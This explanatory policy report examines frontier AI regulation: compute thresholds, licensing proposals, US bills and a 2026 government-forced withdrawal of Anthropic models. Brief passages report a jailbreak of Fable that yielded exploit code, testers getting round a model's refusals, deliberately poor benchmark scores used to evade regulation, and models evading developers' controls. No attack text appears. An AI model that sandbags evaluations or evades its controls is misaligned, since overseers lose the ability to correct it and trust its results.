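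That is little help if the regulator never learns of the large model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold but never puts on the market, selling only the student. The European Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Covering every student of an above-threshold teacher would deal with this case, but it would also cover a small translation model distilled from a large general one. And a start-up that trained on answers from another company's model might have no way of knowing how much compute that model took.

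### Extra computation at inference

A user can get better results from a model without more training by having it write out longer reasoning, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. In one maths test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. Under their proposed fix, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be treated as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it used 10¹⁴ FLOP per request instead of its usual 10¹¹ or so.

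After a model is released, users often choose how much inference to pay for, so the same weights could count as a 10²⁴ model for one customer and a 10²⁶ model for another. A thousandfold increase in the cost of every answer would ruin most chatbot businesses, which makes heavier inference an unattractive way to avoid regulation. The cost would matter less to a criminal who needed one very good answer.

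OpenAI's small reasoning models are a real example of the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) reports that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in maths and coding a few months after o1's release. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small models probably fell below 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler would not count inference compute toward the threshold. They would have evaluators use these techniques in testing, and they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer against future improvements. That seems more workable than converting each customer's usage into training compute, but evaluators would still test only the models that had crossed the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that compute thresholds remain a useful screen at the training stage but don't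 govern what happens afterwards.

### Specialised models

Some potentially dangerous models never needed much compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein structures, take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Data quality matters more for these tools, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with scale. According to Hooker, models that write code also tend to need less compute.

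Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded this threshold sixfold without appearing to be decidedly riskier than earlier models, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but was trained mostly on other material, so it probably would not have qualified as a biological model.

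### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. It is linked to risk only through a chain from compute to loss, loss to capabilities, and capabilities to risk, and each link is imperfect. In a simple linear chain, if each link had a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.73. They consider that good enough for a first filter.

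A regulator needs some way to choose which models to test, because nobody could test them all for their ability to help with biological weapons. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues that measuring danger directly, as critics of thresholds propose, would require expensive tests on every new model and hurt start-ups most.

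Heim and Koessler also reply that better techniques benefit large models too, and that some work better on large models. A small model may match last year's frontier models, but it is unlikely to overtake a current model trained with 100 times the compute. If the aim is to notice a new dangerous ability when it first appears, testing the largest models is a sensible way to spend a limited budget.

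This defence of the threshold as a filter works much better for harmless models it covers than for dangerous models it misses. If the threshold covers a harmless model, testing can reveal the error and the regulator can lift the extra duties, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold might never be tested. Distilled and specialised models therefore matter even if they are rare.

Covering too many models is also a problem, particularly under licensing. Heim and Koessler recommend that crude measures trigger light duties, and that the threshold rise as the duties get stricter. Notifying a regulator costs a company little, but waiting for permission to release a model can cost it months of sales, so an argument for notification at 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't justify licensing at the same level. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed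 safety threshold of 10²⁵ because leading models now use roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it could burden smaller developers and favour better-funded ones, which is a reasonable objection to a licensing threshold.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

If compute only selects models for testing, decisions about what happens after testing need another basis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using capability thresholds for most of those decisions. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if its model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

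A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. Under US aviation guidance, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a government might set a maximum acceptable increase in the chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to an attack and estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit. That estimate would become the capability threshold. Such estimates are still highly unreliable for AI, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

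Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds voluntarily. Each has a safety framework in which certain model abilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

### Capabilities or companies as the trigger

A law could drop the compute threshold and apply to any model with dangerous capabilities. This would track the danger more closely, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Finding one would make a company subject to the law, and a company that ran no tests could say it knew of none. With a compute threshold, the duty to test doesn't depend on what the company expects to find.

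A cheaper kind of capability trigger uses general benchmark scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Either definition could cover a strong distilled model that falls below a compute threshold. A company could deliberately make its model score badly to avoid the trigger, although poor public scores would put off customers.

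Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the developer. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous through a failure anywhere in the firm. Regulating the company could cover its small models, its internal use of unreleased models and how it protects research secrets. It would also avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. A company might split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and the attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

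The main weakness is that dangerous abilities could spread to models made outside those companies, well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they "do not have any very good answer" to that.

Two hypothetical cases show where each trigger works. In the first, a start-up with 30 employees uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on biological data, and the model turns out to be able to design dangerous toxins. In the second, a logistics company downloads an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and runs 10,000 copies as agents that can send payments, write emails and change working software.

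| Trigger | Start-up's biology model | Logistics company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Misses it | Misses them |
| Biology threshold of 10²³ FLOP | Catches it, along with harmless models | Misses them |
| General benchmark score | Probably misses it | Covers the model if it scores near the frontier, whatever the number of copies |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Catches it if someone runs the test | Catches them only if testers include the agents' tools and permissions |
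| Developer spending above $1 billion a year | Misses it | May cover the model's developer, but not the logistics company |

A compute threshold misses both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger also misses the start-up, and it catches the logistics company's model only if that model came from a large developer. For the start-up, the best option is probably a narrow duty to test models of any size trained on certain kinds of dangerous biological data. That would sacrifice much of the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

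### Whether agents need a different trigger

Hooker objected that a FLOP count describes a single model, while the risk often comes from the system around it. She found no guidance on whether to add up the compute of several models that work together, or on how to treat agents that use tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

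Counting inference compute wouldn't solve this. Suppose the logistics company's model has 100 billion active parameters, so it uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each of the 10,000 copies processes 50 tokens a second continuously, together they use 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is less than a third of the EU's training threshold. About 250 H100 chips could supply this compute at 40% utilisation, but chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, so the real number might be several times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this company would also cover many ordinary chatbots, which can't move money or alter software.

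The number of users is no better at identifying dangerous models. One criterion for designating a model under the EU AI Act is its reach in the European market. The law presumes that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users, but the logistics company would count as a single user.

A trigger for agents would have to depend on what they can do without a person's approval and how many of them do it at once. It would also have to put duties on the company that runs the agents, since the model's developer may not know they exist. Such a rule could end up covering ordinary business. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that regulated AI by its use and defined important decisions so broadly that a small firm might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. To avoid this, a rule for agents would need a short list of permissions that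 trigger it, such as control of large payments or critical infrastructure.

A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026 takes a narrower approach, addressing agents only when they are used for AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, have advised one of its co-sponsors. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would cap the share of their compute that goes to AI research, including the compute used to run agents. It would also bar them from using a frontier model internally to automate this research for a set period after they last changed its weights. It would not limit how many agents the logistics company could run.

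## What would a licence require, and who would decide?

A government can license the company that develops a model, a single training run, the release of the finished model, or the auditor who examines it. Aviation has something like all four. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airlines, issues experimental certificates for test flights, certifies each type of aircraft, and authorises private engineers to do some of its checking.

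A developer's licence depends on how the company behaves, such as how it guards its model weights and whether it reports accidents. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal came closest to this, since the agency he proposed could have taken a licence away. One licence can cover every model a company makes, including those it uses only internally. But revoking it could close the whole business, and a regulator may hesitate to do that over one bad model.

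A licence for a training run is required before there are any weights to steal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier AI, would require one, followed by a separate approval for release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as would the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. No company could offer an advanced system in interstate commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). As introduced, the bill also calls for a plan that recommends certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results.

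In the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed licensing auditors, which would leave developers free to train and release models without a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors, called IVOs, and the largest developers would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

### One model's path to approval

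*Certified Safe* takes its stages from the FAA's certification of aircraft types. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100 days on about 87,000 H100 chips. The company, its forecasts and its test results are invented, but the stages come from the proposal.

The company consults the regulator at the ideation stage, before it builds the model, so that it can find out at little expense what evidence it will need later.

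The company then applies for a Training Authorization, which it needs before it can start the run. The authorization specifies the model's details, a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities will develop during training. The regulator also verifies the safety and security measures it has agreed with the company. In this case, the company predicts that by day 100 its model will be slightly better than its last one at finding software flaws. Inspectors find that too many employees can copy the weights, and the company has to fix that before training starts.

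While the model trains, the regulator writes a Certification Basis, which lists every requirement for legal release, and the company writes a certification plan, which proposes experiments to show that the model meets each one. Suppose there are 12 requirements and training lasts 100 days. On day 60, the company tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and finds that it is already far better at detecting software flaws than was forecast for day 100. The regulator then has 40 days to add a thirteenth requirement and agree on an experiment with the company. If it examined only finished models, it would not learn about this ability until training ended.

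After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and checks them against the list. The model meets 12 of the 13 requirements. It is supposed to refuse to break into other people's systems, but testers easily get round the refusals, so the company can't release it. The company restricts the security features to customers whose identity it has checked, adds monitoring and repeats the experiment, and the model passes. The regulator then issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal release, and instructions for continued safety, which cover the company's duties after release.

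The process depends on a good list of requirements, because a model could meet all 13 and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to list. *Certified Safe* includes among the main challenges writing a list that is specific, comprehensive and possible to demonstrate, and designing experiments reliable enough to demonstrate it. Enforcement is also difficult, because the weights stay on the company's own servers throughout. Its engineers could use the model internally without a deployment card, and the regulator might not find out. This is one reason *Certified Safe* recommends stronger whistleblower protections and oversight from early development onwards.

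The aviation record is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, over more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft type the FAA had certified. FAA examiners also have decades of accident reports showing what can go wrong. For AI there is "little agreement around key risks", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend.

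### What enacted laws require

No enacted law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois would make this company wait for permission. The EU AI Act requires notification and risk management. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will require much the same from January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement will take effect later.

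These state laws mostly hold a company to its own published framework, and the state can fine a company that breaks it. But a company could write a lax framework and follow it, and a disclosure law gives officials little recourse beyond publicity. The laws' effect therefore depends largely on how officials use the information they receive. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well outside the state.

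New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This was a prohibition rather than a licence, because each company would have judged its own model and the state could have sued if it judged badly. The 2026 amendments then brought the law into line with California's. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which differ greatly from the licensing discussed in 2023.

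### Three proposals in Congress

In late 2026 several members of Congress moved back towards government control over model releases. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would have IVOs carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice. The use of outside evaluators fits Schiff's earlier argument for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, made in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

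The SAFE AI Act is a House discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public deployment. That would address the weakness in the *Certified Safe* example, where engineers could use an unapproved model without anyone outside the company knowing. Models would have to meet binding federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that still seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power is not quite a licence, but the practical difference might be small for a company that had to satisfy both the evaluators and the standards.

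The SAFE draft also covers more than individual models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as a floor, so states could adopt stronger ones.

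Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least. It keeps the licensed auditors and the power to block a model, but sets no binding federal safety standards. She published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte, who led the July bill, had not formally joined the new version by early December.

The July bill would set minimum requirements for what developers' safety frameworks cover, such as how a company protects its model weights. These requirements differ from safety standards, which limit how dangerous the model itself may be. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, whereas the revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

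In statements from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supporters of the July bill said they wanted to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called "a fifty-state patchwork". That is a fair concern for a company with customers in every state. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that the bill's forerunner would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law, though he thought it was the best federal framework proposed up to then. If Congress removes state rules and the federal regulator turns out to be weak, states can't make up for it with rules of their own.

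Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026 that would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks. It would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators had not published the bill's text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

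### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft is the company's proposal and is not before Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

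*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, making its own detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

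Outside evaluators would examine the companies, as under the FRONTIER Act, but they would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised the FRONTIER Act's forerunner, expects such evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". That seems likely when the company chooses the evaluator and no regulator can reject a bad one. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators later, so Congress would have to pass another law if the audits proved worthless.

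Hashim does find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected sensible policies it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the part that overrides state laws. That change would not affect the court procedure, which is the larger obstacle to blocking a model.

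### Who has to prove what

In the *Certified Safe* process, the company must show that its model meets every requirement, and a model with unclear results is not released. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order against a model if the developer asked for a hearing.

Suppose companies finish 20 models in a year. Tests clear 16 of them but can't settle the other four, one of which is dangerous. If the companies must prove their models safe, all four stay off the market, including three harmless ones. If the government must prove them dangerous, all four go on sale, including the dangerous one. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how easy it is to correct. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so releasing one on uncertain evidence may be tolerable. The case for making the developer prove safety first is much stronger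 for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both put the burden on the government, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before restricting a model, which could remain available in the meantime. Because the risk must also be imminent, the government would have to wait until harm was close and then wait again for a court.

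The July bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in property damage, would occur in a single incident. The risk that a model would help thousands of criminals commit small thefts might therefore not count, however large the total losses. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the bill did not have this limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

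IVOs under the July bill would apply another test, which is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Regulators approve medicines in a similar way, but a medicine's benefits are much easier to bound. If hundreds of millions of people use a model for work, an auditor could put its benefits at many billions of dollars a year and accept a disturbing amount of risk. Auditors might also disagree widely, since the answer depends on how they weigh benefits like faster programming against risks like a small chance of a pandemic.

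| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What needs permission | Who examines the model or company | If officials make no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Policy report | Training run and release | The developer runs tests and the regulator verifies them | The model waits |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Release | IVOs | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators | The developer may release a model that has gone through testing and meets the standards |
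| FRONTIER Act, July version | House bill | Auditors | Licensed IVOs, for the largest developers | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House proposal | Auditors | Licensed IVOs | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Nothing | Registered evaluators | The developer may release the model |

### If the regulator is late

Drug regulators have faced this problem before. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, as *Certified Safe* recounts, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug, after which the manufacturer could start selling it. In 1962,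 after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days.

An AI developer's blueprint for federal oversight has the same weakness, because companies could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

An office with six review teams, each taking three months to examine a model, could finish 24 reviews a year. If companies submit 30 models a year, the backlog grows by six annually, and after two years a new applicant waits six months for its review to start. If the law instead approves models automatically when a deadline passes, there is no backlog, but about six models a year are approved without examination. Fixing either problem requires more examiners or fewer models to review. Congress could reduce the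 number of reviews by setting the licensing threshold well above the notification threshold, which seems consistent with Heim and Koessler's advice on stricter duties.

A regulator can also be late because it does not exist yet. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, binding standards would arrive around September 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen nearly fivefold at the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimates. The July FRONTIER Act is faster, allowing 180 days for the rules on licensing IVOs, but the government would then have to find auditors good enough to license.

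### Objections to licensing

A common objection is that licensing would protect the companies already in front. The fees need not be a serious problem. At $3.38 per H100-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs roughly $230 million in compute, so even a $10 million application would add only about 4%. Delay is a bigger problem, because an established company can keep selling its last model while it waits, but a newcomer with a single product earns nothing. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by beginning its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by giving first-time applicants a fixed timetable. Large companies may also gain influence over a weak regime. Anthropic's draft, for example, would let the company choose evaluators that no regulator had vetted. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to scrutinise who writes the rules, whichever kind of rule Congress picks.

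Critics also doubt that the government could hire enough people who understand frontier models, because companies can pay them far more and already employ many of the best candidates. Private IVOs would have to recruit from the same small group, and they would also earn fees from the companies they inspect. Because of this risk, the July FRONTIER Act calls for annual reports from Congress's audit office on how independent IVOs are. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That argument is persuasive while the number of companies stays small, but would become less so if the threshold caught dozens of developers.

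Delay also harms people outside the company. A model that could help find a treatment or repair insecure software does no good while it waits for review, and a company abroad may release a similar one first. Supporters of licensing can answer that regulators could approve a model in stages. In the *Certified Safe* example, the regulator could have let the public use most of the model while the company fixed the security features. Staged release would reduce the harm considerably, though a company would still have to hold back its most useful new features for a while.

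Licensing may also conflict with the First Amendment, because American courts are especially wary of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof, act quickly and allow prompt review by a court. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel applied those requirements to export licences for encryption source code and ruled against the government. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

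The government could argue that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights, and that a licence would depend on what a model can do, not the views it expresses. That argument looks stronger for a paid service run on a company's own servers than for weights that a researcher wants to publish. If courts applied *Freedman*, the *Certified Safe* process would be hard to defend because the developer has to prove its case before release. The July FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and provides an expedited hearing.

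Open-weight developers have the most to lose from licensing. A licence that required them to monitor customers or withdraw a model after publication would amount to a ban on open release. A high threshold would exempt most of them, and a 10²⁶ rule, for instance, would exempt Llama 3.1 405B. Above the threshold, a regulator has good reason to ask for more evidence, because inspectors can't collect files that people have already copied. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. A regulator could license a model first as a hosted service, watch how people use it for a year, and then decide whether the developer may publish the weights. Researchers would have to wait for the weights, and a developer in another country could publish a comparable model without US approval.

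## What happened when Washington began approving releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government got one leading AI company to withdraw its best models and another to delay a launch, although no statute required a licence to release a model. The withdrawal is the clearest test so far of whether a government can force an advanced model out of public use.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
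| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected partners | Company decision |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Executive order; companies may choose to take part |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export control |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on Anthropic | End of the export control |
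| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely | Company decision, after government testing |
| Early August | The White House completes its review framework | Voluntary and unpublished |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |

### Mythos and the June order

Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly and shared it only with selected partners, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

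The announcement set off months of argument in Washington. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but drafts of the executive order ruled that out. In May, Trump abandoned a version that would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model, and the order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

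Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cyber capabilities rather than a compute threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and help choose those partners. Testing cyber capabilities avoids most of the weaknesses of compute as a proxy. But developers can't run the classified test themselves to find out whether a model qualifies, and a model that was poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would not be covered.

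Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, however, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

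At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model or make it available to any "foreign person", according to the text in News Times (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He threatened criminal charges, PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg.

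Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar from using the models. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Kahn's article, posted at 12:25 a.m. the next day, described the models as disabled, so the worldwide withdrawal took at most about seven hours.

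Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those customers could still use older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would probably do far more damage, and officials might hesitate longer before ordering it.

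The speed also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company objected publicly but obeyed, and could do so quickly because customers reached the models through services it could turn off. A developer willing to risk prosecution could have stalled or moved the weights abroad. Commerce's order ended public access but let American employees keep using the models inside the company. Because the models could keep running, the episode provides no evidence about whether anyone could stop a model that was acting against its operators.

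### The disputed reason

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did little for security, because attackers could get the same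 help from other models.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to judge between the two accounts.

Anthropic's history with the administration made Commerce's motive harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This does not prove that Commerce was retaliating, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dispel.

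### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a company to apply for an export licence, without public rule-making. Such letters suit an emergency because a single official can issue one in an afternoon. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

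Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for cutting off users in Britain or Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to restrict every foreign person in the world.

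A more basic question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, since the user gets text and the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law was inadequate.

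Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework at least plausible, because some outputs might be controlled technology if they help build cyber weapons. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular outputs. Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted only the weights, though that would not have affected ordinary customers.

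Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, much sooner than a court would normally decide such a question. In practice, Anthropic's remedy was to negotiate with the department that had issued the order. This falls well short of the prompt court review that *Freedman* requires, though that case may not apply to AI models.

Review inside the government was also limited. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on the letter, although they do have to sign off on licence applications. In a letter of 18 June, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties had already asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the law requires for interim controls. They also asked who would decide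 whether to restore access, and on what criteria. The signers included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

### How access returned

Lutnick's first letter set no conditions for ending the restrictions. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, therefore returned first, for American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

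By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made four public commitments as well. It would:

- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks;
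- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common standard for the industry.

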